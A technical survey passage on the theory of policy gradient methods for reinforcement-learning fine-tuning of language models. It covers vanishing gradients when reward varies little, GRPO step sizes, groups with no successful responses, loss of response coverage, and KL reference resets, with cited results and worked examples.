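Learning from one long run is difficult when a policy mixes slowly, meaning that the states it visits depend for a long time on where it started. The critic may then receive data from only one part of the environment for a long time and estimate values elsewhere poorly. Earlier proofs therefore assumed that all policies mix well, and many algorithms added random actions to ensure exploration. The bound from Hu and colleagues requires neither. It assumes only that at least one optimal policy can reach every state from every other, and that rewards and transitions are linear in the features the critic uses.

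In the proof, a policy that stays close to $\bar\pi$ keeps taking every action that $\bar\pi$ takes, so it mixes at a guaranteed rate. The critic's samples are then representative and its estimates accurate, which keeps the next policy close to $\bar\pi$. The same argument then applies to that policy. Because the critic provides an estimate for every action, the method also avoids dividing a single reward by a small probability, the step that lets sampled natural policy gradient commit to a wrong output.

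The guarantee is weak in practice, though. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and three actions, it allows a divergence of about 101. In a one-state problem with two tied actions, a divergence that large would let the probability of one action fall to about $10^{-88}$. Hu and colleagues call the bias weak because the policy stays within a certain distance of $\bar\pi$ but need not converge to it. The mixing rate can also be very poor, as in their example of a combination lock that needs $n$ correct actions in a row. Halving the probability of each correct action can reduce the chance of opening the lock from about 37% to $1/2^n$, or about one in a million for 20 actions.

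The method also learns slowly, needing on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{16}$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. An earlier analysis that assumed good mixing and added random exploration required on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$. Many of the samples go to training the critic, because its errors can break ties between equally good actions. If the critic persistently overestimates one of two such actions by $\delta$, their logits move apart by $\eta\delta$ at every update, and the probability of the other action eventually goes to zero.

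### The exact limit

Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that natural policy gradient with exact values and infinitesimal steps converges, in problems with several states, to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. The distance is the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits that state. If training starts from the uniform policy, it converges to the optimal policy with the highest entropy under the same weighting.

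They also proved that at time $t$ the policy is exactly the one that maximises

$$R(\pi) - \frac{1}{t}\, D(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the normalised discounted reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $D$ is that weighted divergence. The algorithm has no explicit penalty for leaving the starting policy, but it follows the same path as a series of problems that do have one, with a penalty that fades as training continues. In a bandit, the formula gives $\pi_t(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{t r_a}$, which keeps the ratio between tied actions fixed.

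A different measure of distance can select a different optimal policy. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses a version that measures distance between the frequencies of state-action pairs, and shows that this version converges to the optimal frequencies closest to the initial ones. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (2026) proves that, for a broader family of distance measures, the policy converges to a single optimum even when there are several. Most earlier work had shown only that the policy's value converges, which would allow the policy to keep drifting among equally good alternatives.

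## Language models on prompts where reward barely varies

On some prompts, a language model trained by policy gradient hardly improves because almost all of its responses get the same reward. Suppose the task is to describe a table in one sentence, but the model just continues the table. It may produce thousands of different continuations, all with zero reward. Every advantage is then close to zero, so training barely changes the probability of any response.

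In a softmax bandit, the gradient vanishes when the policy puts almost all its probability on one output. Language models rarely put that much probability on a single full response, but they can spread it over many equally bad ones.

### The small-variance bound

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, which they published in 2024. For a single prompt, let $V$ be the expected reward, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the policy, and $N$ the number of tokens in a response. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, then

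$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,N\kappa\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. (Formally, it is the largest operator norm of the logits' Jacobian.) The bound doesn't contain $V$, so a small $\sigma$ makes the gradient small even when the expected reward is far from its best.

To prove the bound, we pick a distance $c$ and separate the responses whose reward is within $c$ of $V$ from the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$. Their rewards differ from $V$ by at most 2, and the gradient of a response's log-probability has length at most $2N\kappa$, so these responses contribute at most $4N\kappa\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient. We then replace their rewards with $V$, which puts every reward within $c$ of $V$. The choice of any one token can now change the expected reward by at most $2c$, so all $N$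 positions together contribute at most $2N\kappa c$. Setting $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ turns these two limits into $4N\kappa\sigma^{2/3}$ and $2N\kappa\sigma^{2/3}$, which add up to the bound.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting $V$ as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so $\nabla V$ is the average of $(r - V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of $\nabla V$ is at most $2N\kappa\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.001$ this is $0.002N\kappa$, compared with $0.06N\kappa$ from the theorem. The exponent of $\sigma$ can't in general be raised above 1, since a prompt with two equally likely outputs, with rewards $V+\sigma$ and $V-\sigma$, has a gradient proportional to $\sigma$.

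*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) derives a related limit that doesn't depend on the size of the network. If a step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\delta$, it can raise the expected reward by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With pass-or-fail reward and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is about 2.2 percentage points for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.4 points for one it solves 1% of the time.

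The usual optimisers don't solve this problem. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with little reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues proved that PPO's average gradient stays close to the gradient of expected reward while the policy stays close to the one that produced the batch. The cross-entropy gradient, by contrast, needn't vanish until the loss is nearly minimal.

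### The exact form for pass-or-fail reward

When a checker marks each response 1 or 0, there is an exact formula. Let $p$ be the success rate, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses. Only correct responses earn reward, so $\nabla p = p\,g^+$. Over all responses, the log-probability gradient averages to zero, so $p\,g^+ = -(1-p)\,g^-$. Therefore

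$$\nabla p = (1-p)\,p\,g^+ + p\cdot p\,g^+ = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call the difference $g^+ - g^-$ the gradient gap. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as rewards from a program that checks answers.) The gap is $(-0.78, -0.22, +1)$ for the three-answer question from the start, where the correct answer C had a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the gap by $0.1 \times 0.9$ gives $(-0.07, -0.02, +0.09)$, the same average update as before.

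The variance $\sigma^2$ of a pass-or-fail reward is also $p(1-p)$, so the gradient is $\sigma^2$ times the gap. The gap's length is at most $4N\kappa$, so for these rewards the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\sigma^2$.

Other objectives multiply the same gap by a different factor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, at least when the standard deviation is exact. For the log-likelihood of success, the counterpart of the supervised objective, the factor is $1-p$.

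| Success rate | Expected reward | Divided by standard deviation | Log-likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Razin and colleagues analyzed how this affects training time in a linear classifier whose inputs are perpendicular, so that examples don't affect each other. They assume exact gradients, a reward of 1 for the correct label and $-1$ for the others, and wrong labels that start out equally likely. Training on reward takes time at least of order $1/\sigma^2$ to make the correct label the most likely, while training with cross-entropy takes time at most of order $\ln(1/\sigma)$. The earlier example with one correct and one wrong output showed the same contrast.

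### Experiments on GPT-2 and T5

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts were in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both far smaller than today's models. They estimated the standard deviation of the reward from ten responses per prompt. Three datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (tables to describe in a sentence) and CommonGen (sentences to write from given words). The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task.

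PPO changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 under PPO but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where most prompts with little variation already had high reward, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods. Across the seven datasets, PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning where low-variance prompts were more common.

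This comparison can't separate vanishing gradients from poor exploration, because a model that never samples a good response would show the same pattern. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They pretrained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label per example. For some examples, the rewarded label wasn't among the pretraining labels. On those examples, the networks failed to reach high reward in a reasonable time with reward training, but learned the correct labels quickly with cross-entropy training. The result was the same when the wrong labels earned a fairly high reward, so the obstacle was low variance rather than low reward.

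On the text datasets, Razin and colleagues tried three common fixes, which were raising the learning rate, changing the temperature (a number that divides the logits) and adding an entropy bonus. None of them beat the default settings. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so the low-variance prompts still contribute comparatively little. Changing the temperature or adding an entropy bonus can produce a larger gradient, but with so many possible responses, that gradient is unlikely to point towards a good one.

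A short phase of supervised fine-tuning before PPO did work. On NarrativeQA, with 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase. The short phase also left far fewer prompts with almost no variation in reward. It only had to make the model produce some responses that earned more reward than others, not teach it the whole task.

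### Accurate reward models with little variance

Reward variance depends on the reward model as well as the policy. Ranking accuracy, the usual metric for reward models, does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 ranks them in the same order as one that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

If a reward model compresses all its scores into a narrow range, multiplying them by a constant undoes the compression. This doesn't help if the model separates rare responses clearly but gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy usually produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that in this situation even perfect accuracy doesn't prevent slow training. If $v$ is the average initial reward variance over the training prompts, then raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of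 order $v^{-1/3}$. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

This bound holds for any language model with a softmax over tokens, assuming exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. For policies with an independently adjustable logit for each response, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all the others.

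In the main experiment, Razin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on instructions and then trained it with policy gradient on UltraFeedback prompts, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They compared five trained reward models with an artificial one that kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. On the policy's own responses, the five had accuracies between 59% and 66% and reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The artificial one had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the five raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

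After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy becomes more important in longer runs, where training on an inaccurate proxy can eventually lower the true reward.

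In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance for every policy and the largest gain in its own score. It was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, as the theory predicts, because a reward model may separate the typical responses of one policy but not those of another. (High initial variance doesn't guarantee fast training either, since a policy can still be drawn to a mediocre output.)

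### The gradient gap and the step size

For pass-or-fail reward, the factor $p(1-p)$ disappears if we measure progress by the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the log-odds is exactly the gradient gap. Suk and Duan use this to analyse any update that moves the parameters a distance $\eta$ in some direction $w$ of length 1. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the inner product of $w$ with the gap. For small enough steps, they prove that

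$$\big|\,\text{change in log-odds} - \eta\,\Delta\mu\,\big| \le (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2,$$

where $G$ is the greatest possible length of a response's log-probability gradient and $L$ limits how fast that gradient changes with the parameters. If $\eta$ is at most $\Delta\mu/(2L+16G^2)$, each step gains at least $\eta\,\Delta\mu/2$. At a gain of 0.1 per step, it takes 46 steps to go from a success rate of 1% to 50%, and another 46 to reach 99%.

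This is less of an improvement on the vanishing-gradient results than it sounds, because $\eta$ is the distance the parameters actually move. Ordinary policy gradient moves them by the learning rate times $p(1-p)$ times the length of the gap, so at a fixed learning rate it takes tiny steps when success is rare. Longer steps would require either a much higher learning rate, which would also apply to every other prompt in the batch, or a method that scales each prompt's update separately. Estimating the gap from samples also requires some correct responses among them.

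Steps that are too long can drive the success rate to zero, even when every update points in a helpful direction. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which this happens, with the success rate falling at every step. The failure starts at a step size of $60\,\Delta\mu/(L+G^2)$, which is more than 500 times the size they prove safe. The theory therefore establishes how the largest safe step size scales, but not its value for a particular model.

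One thing it depends on is the length of the responses. With a typical length of $T$ tokens, the safe step size is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta\mu\,(1-p)}{T},$$

so doubling the length halves it. GRPO in its original form divides each response's update by its length, which matches this scaling. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation, doesn't have this protection.

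The reverse is true for the success rate $p$. GRPO's step is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while the safe size is proportional to $1-p$. If the two are equal at a success rate of 50%, GRPO's step is ten times the safe size at 99%. Dr. GRPO's step is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it shrinks as fast as the safe size when $p$ approaches 1. Suk and Duan suggest that GRPO's oversized steps could be why its runs sometimes level off below 100%. This is still a hypothesis, because the factor $1-p$ appears in their guarantee of success but not in their example of failure. In the full theorem, the safe size also stops shrinking once $p$ is close enough to 1.

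They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, DeepScaleR and DAPO-17k). At each step they estimated the gap from the size of the GRPO gradient, and they plotted accuracy against the running total of $\eta\,\Delta\mu$. The curve had roughly the predicted shape on all three datasets, but for small steps this is mostly what a first-order approximation implies. They didn't vary the step size to find the point of collapse, so they did not test the threshold on language models.

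### Groups with no success

In GRPO, a small $p(1-p)$ usually shows up as a group of responses that all fail. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation would mean dividing zero by zero, and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, standard implementations set the result to zero. A group of $G$ responses contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$:

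| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The average success rate over a dataset can hide the problem. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that the average of $(1-p)^G$ over prompts is what matters. If a model solves half the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, its average success rate is 25%, but 50% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 10% if every prompt had a 25% success rate.

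*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of $-0.86$ between the share of prompts with no correct response and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This is weak evidence that such prompts hinder training, since a worse model will fail on more prompts anyway.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the gradient from rare successes less in practice than in the exact formula. At a success rate of 1%, the formula multiplies the gradient by 10. But in a group of eight responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, when one succeeds and seven fail, so the gradient grows only about threefold on average. Groups with no success still contribute no gradient. The division also gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always solves, where there is little left to learn.

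*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to rare successes by dividing by the success rate instead. The paper tests this on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, by rewarding a network for naming the correct class.

ImageNet has labels, so the same network can also train with cross-entropy. From a low initial success rate, REINFORCE with a baseline made almost no progress, even with very many samples per image. The new method came close to cross-entropy once it had enough samples. It is more limited with few samples. At a success rate of 1%, eight responses let it multiply the gradient by about 7 instead of the full 100. Like REINFORCE, it learns nothing from a group with no successes.

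Another common step is to drop uniform groups, in which every response succeeds or every response fails. Suk and Duan describe this filter as part of DAPO, a successor to GRPO. It stops uninformative groups from taking up space in the batch, but it can't provide a signal for the prompts it removes. It can also prevent some harm when training includes a KL penalty. Without the filter, a uniform group contributes only the penalty's gradient, which, according to *VeriGate*, can make the policy drift or even unlearn on hard prompts.

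### Finding a signal on failed prompts

Punishing the failed responses would produce a nonzero update. But Ding (2026) points out in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* that this update can only push probability away from sampled failures, not towards a success. With so many possible wrong responses, most of that probability is likely to go to other wrong ones.

Partial rewards don't guarantee a training signal either. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can earn a reward between 0 and 1 for a fallback response, and proves that the gradient of expected reward still vanishes as the policy saturates. *VeriGate* instead uses a model to score individual steps only when the checker gives every response the same reward, which limits the policy's opportunities to exploit the scoring model's errors.

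Other methods make success more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a curriculum to bring problems within the model's reach. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the response with part of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that part to reach a target success rate. The model trains only on the tokens it adds, and it gets no such help during evaluation. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half, and raising the success rate $p$ from 0.1% to 50% makes it about 250 times as large. But this increase applies to the partly solved problem, and any improvement on the original problem depends on how much of what the model learns carries over.

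Ding's method temporarily changes the model rather than the prompt. When all 16 responses to a prompt fail, the method trains a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the network, for four steps on the reference solutions to such prompts. The model then generates new responses with the adapter, and any successful ones replace failed ones in the batch. The method trains the main network on this batch with GRPO, using probability ratios to correct for the adapter's influence, and discards the adapter. About 43% of the groups with no successful responses gained at least one.

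Ding compared this method with the same training without the adapter, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and five random seeds. On four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, scored with 1, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, the method scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 3.8 points. The baseline never used the reference solutions, so the gain reflects extra information as well as a better way of using it. The correction for the adapter is approximate, and Ding doesn't claim that the method converges.

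## Starting from a pretrained model: lost coverage and reference resets

When a base model almost never succeeds on a prompt, policy gradient has little to learn from. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that training may also fail when the base model already produces the best response fairly often, and that a change to the usual KL penalty fixes this failure.

### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

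Let $\mathcal Y^*_x$ be the set of responses with the highest reward on prompt $x$. The response coverage of a policy is

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x \mid x)}\right].$$

If a policy produces a best response with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one. Coverage is the average of this number over prompts, so smaller is better and 1 is perfect.

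Coverage bounds how often a model fails under best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training. The model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a checker keeps the one with the highest reward. This fails only if none of the $N$ is a best response, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. That is at most $1/(Np)$, so the average failure rate over prompts is at most $C_\pi/N$. With a coverage of 6, 600 responses per prompt guarantee a failure rate below 1%. If the success probability is exactly 1/6 on every prompt, 26 responses are enough.

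Because coverage averages reciprocals, a few prompts with almost no chance of success can dominate it. In the earlier example, where five prompts in 100 had a success probability of $10^{-20}$, coverage is about $5 \times 10^{18}$, although best-of-N works well on the other 95. A guarantee stated in terms of coverage is therefore of little use for such prompts, which is consistent with the barrier for outcome rewards.

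Huang and colleagues call a training method coverage-preserving if the samples and gradient steps it needs grow only polynomially with the base model's coverage, the required accuracy and the complexity of the policy class. REINFORCE is not coverage-preserving, even with exact gradients, although best-of-N meets the corresponding standard for sampling.

### How the best response disappears

Their counterexample has one prompt and a policy with a separate logit for each response. For a target shortfall of $\varepsilon$, meaning the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible, the rewards and starting probabilities are:

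| Response | Reward | Base model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $1$ | 1/6 |
| Second-best | $1 - 3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ others, together | $0$ | 1/2 |

The base model's coverage is 6. The top two responses are nearly tied, and when two responses tie exactly, $e^{-\theta_a} - e^{-\theta_b}$ stays constant under exact gradients. If we set each starting logit to the log of its response's probability, the exponential starts at 6 for the best response and 3 for the second-best. As the second-best response's logit grows without limit, the best response's exponential can fall only to 3, so its weight in the softmax at most doubles.

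The large number of bad responses also matters, because each one is so rare that its logit hardly moves, and their combined weight stays close to where it started. Their probability falls because the logit of the second-best response rises, which also lowers the probability of the best response. If the gap between the top two is small enough to ignore, the best response has about 0.04% of the probability by the time the second-best has 99.9%. Expected reward rises throughout this phase.

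The small gap in reward eventually favours the best response, but by then its tiny probability scales down its gradient. Huang and colleagues prove that its probability falls to roughly $e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. With a learning rate of 1/5, the largest they allow, their explicit constants give:

| Target shortfall | Best response's probability falls below | Gradient steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
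| 0.01 | no useful bound | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 388 | 681 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

During the 57 billion steps in the last row, the policy's reward is at most a few ten-thousandths below the maximum, because even a policy that always gives the second-best response earns 0.9997. The theorem shows that good initial coverage can't guarantee fast convergence to high accuracy, but not that ordinary training runs lose much reward this way.

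The construction also requires graded rewards. When every response scores 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability of a best response, so raising the expected reward on a single prompt also improves coverage there. With pass-or-fail rewards and exact gradients, coverage can get worse only if training raises the expected reward on some prompts while lowering it on others.

### Why a penalty towards the base model doesn't help

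The usual KL penalty towards the base model might seem to protect the best response. With it, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

and the policy that maximises it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\eta r}$. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty.

To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the policy must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second-best. The best response starts out half as likely, so the ratio must grow fourfold. The factor $e^{\eta r}$ multiplies the ratio by $e^{3\varepsilon\eta}$, so $\eta$ must be at least $\ln 4/(3\varepsilon)$. For a target shortfall of 0.0001, the penalty's weight $1/\eta$ can be at most about 0.0002.

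Such a weak penalty takes effect too late because it raises a response's effective reward only in proportion to the logarithm of how far its probability has fallen. After a millionfold drop, the increase is only about 0.003, while the response's gradient is still scaled by its probability, which is now a million times smaller. With the penalty, the proved lower bound on the delay grows like $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ instead of $e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$, but both are exponential.

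### Resetting the reference

A stronger penalty would keep the best response from becoming rare, but it would also stop the policy from improving much. Huang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by penalising distance from the latest policy instead of the base model. In each round, training approximately maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t),$$

and the result becomes the reference for the next round. The exact solution is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$, so after $t$ rounds

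$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{t\eta r}.$$

This is the mirror-descent path that exact natural policy gradient follows.

Here too, a single penalty towards the base model with weight $1/(t\eta)$ has the same solution, so the resets change only how training reaches it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, solving a round exactly changes the ratio of any two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Each round is an easy problem near the current policy, and the best response becomes more likely in every round.

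The bound on the shortfall has a short proof. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a best response after $t$ rounds, $r^*$ the best reward and $V_t$ the expected reward. From the formula for $\pi_{t+1}$,

$$\eta\,(r^* - V_{t+1}) \le \log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}.$$

When we add this up over $t$ rounds, the right-hand side telescopes to at most $\log(1/p_0)$. Expected reward rises every round, so the last gap is the smallest, and $t$ times that gap is no more than the sum. Averaging over prompts gives

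$$r^* - V_t \le \frac{\log C_{\text{base}}}{\eta t},$$

where $r^*$ and $V_t$ now stand for averages. For a coverage of 6, $\eta = 1$ and a target shortfall of 0.01, the bound calls for $\ln 6/0.01$, or about 180 rounds. On the counterexample above, the exact path gets there in 47.

Each round may take many gradient steps, so rounds aren't directly comparable with REINFORCE steps. Huang and colleagues compared total steps on an easier version of the counterexample, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. With exact gradients and the strongest fixed penalty that still allowed the required accuracy, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. With a much stronger penalty and a reset every 100 steps, training took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps, it took 520.

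### When each round is only approximate

Real training can't solve each round exactly, and the errors could build up. The central theorem bounds how much error is tolerable. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and each ends within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

from its exact solution. The final shortfall is then at most $\log(2C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model gave them.

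In the running example, this means 249 rounds, each accurate to a KL divergence of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. "Most prompts" means at least 80% of them. Developers usually take one to four gradient steps per batch and aim for far less precision than this.

To turn this into a complete guarantee, Huang and colleagues assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and the whole response. They analyse a simplified PPO without clipping. Each round draws a batch of responses from the current policy, then takes many gradient steps on it with PPO's probability ratios. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs

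$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}\,B^3}{\varepsilon^3} \ \text{ gradient steps} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C_{\text{base}}\,B^3\,d}{\varepsilon^3} \ \text{ responses},$$

where $B$ is the greatest feature length times the length of the weight vector that gives the reward. With coverage 6, $B = 1$, a target of 0.01 and 4,096 features, that is about 6 million steps and 25 billion responses. These figures are upper bounds and nobody should plan a training run around them. Their value is that they grow polynomially where the lower bound for REINFORCE grows exponentially.

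### What regularisation and clipping each contribute

In this analysis, the KL penalty makes the objective satisfy a Łojasiewicz-type inequality, although the objective still isn't concave. The inequality weakens when the solution favours responses the current policy rarely gives. Setting $\eta = 1/B$ keeps all the relevant probability ratios below fixed constants throughout a round, so training can't get stuck on a plateau. The argument also works if the learner draws new responses at every step, so this benefit doesn't depend on reusing batches.

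Clipping helps with sampling instead. In a more complex network, a few responses might have enormous probability ratios and dominate the estimate from a batch. Clipping caps how much each response can contribute, so the batch size needed depends on the chosen limits and not on how large the ratios become. Huang and colleagues prove this for general policy classes, assuming that the class contains the exact solution of every round and that some optimiser nearly solves the clipped problem. They don't show that gradient ascent can nearly solve it. With fixed features and a strong penalty, the ratios never reach the limits, so clipping has no effect.

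The proof sets the clipping limits at $e^{-2\eta R}$ and $e^{2\eta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward magnitude. With $\eta = 1/R$, ratios can range from 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a penalty about 11 times as strong. Developers usually tune the clipping limits and the penalty strength separately, but the theory suggests tuning them together. It is an open question whether clipping can preserve coverage without a penalty.

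The simplified methods also use raw rewards. With clipping, subtracting a baseline can change the average gradient, because it can turn a positive reward into a negative advantage, which clipping limits differently. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover GRPO.

### Kimi and other training recipes

The Kimi models, a family of Chinese language models, use another way to approximate the same path. Rearranging the formula for an exact round gives

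$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A learner can therefore fit the log-ratio on the left to the rewards by least squares. This has no explicit KL penalty, but the current policy in the denominator plays the same role.

The correct $b(x)$ is hard to compute, so Kimi K2 replaces it with the average reward of several responses. With fixed features, the resulting loss is convex in the parameters, unlike the PPO objective. But the average reward is lower than the correct $b(x)$, and more samples don't remove the error. Huang and colleagues control the error with a stronger penalty, which requires more rounds. A variant of the REBEL algorithm compares two responses to the same prompt, so $b(x)$ cancels out.

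| Method | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C B^3 d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Kimi-style, average reward | $C^{5/4} B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $C^{5/4} B^{7/2} d/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Paired responses | $C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

Developers were resetting the reference before this theory existed. DeepSeek-R1 did so periodically, as did ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long. The ProRL team reported that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning, which is what the theory predicts for a strong fixed penalty. But DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained good reasoning models with no KL penalty at all, so resets aren't necessary for useful gains. Huang and colleagues ran no experiments on language models to measure how much resets help.

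The guarantees for fixed features also require the reward to be a linear function of those features. For a mathematics problem, one fixed weighted sum of the base model's features would have to equal the exact mark for every possible response. The theory treats each response as a single choice, so it doesn't cover the token-by-token ratios that developers use or tasks with many rounds of interaction.

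### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

A coverage-preserving method makes good use of responses the base model can already give. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does anything more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do not. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With a reliable checker, pass@k is also the success rate of best-of-N sampling with $N = k$.

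Trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

Pass-or-fail rewards can easily produce this pattern. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@128 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 72% but pass@128 falls to 80%.

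Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. Results on AIME 2024 were similar, but the sample was much smaller. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, at least on GSM8K.

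Other researchers have reported the opposite. The ProRL team found that prolonged training broadened coverage, but they combined it with reference resets, so their result can't separate the two effects. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

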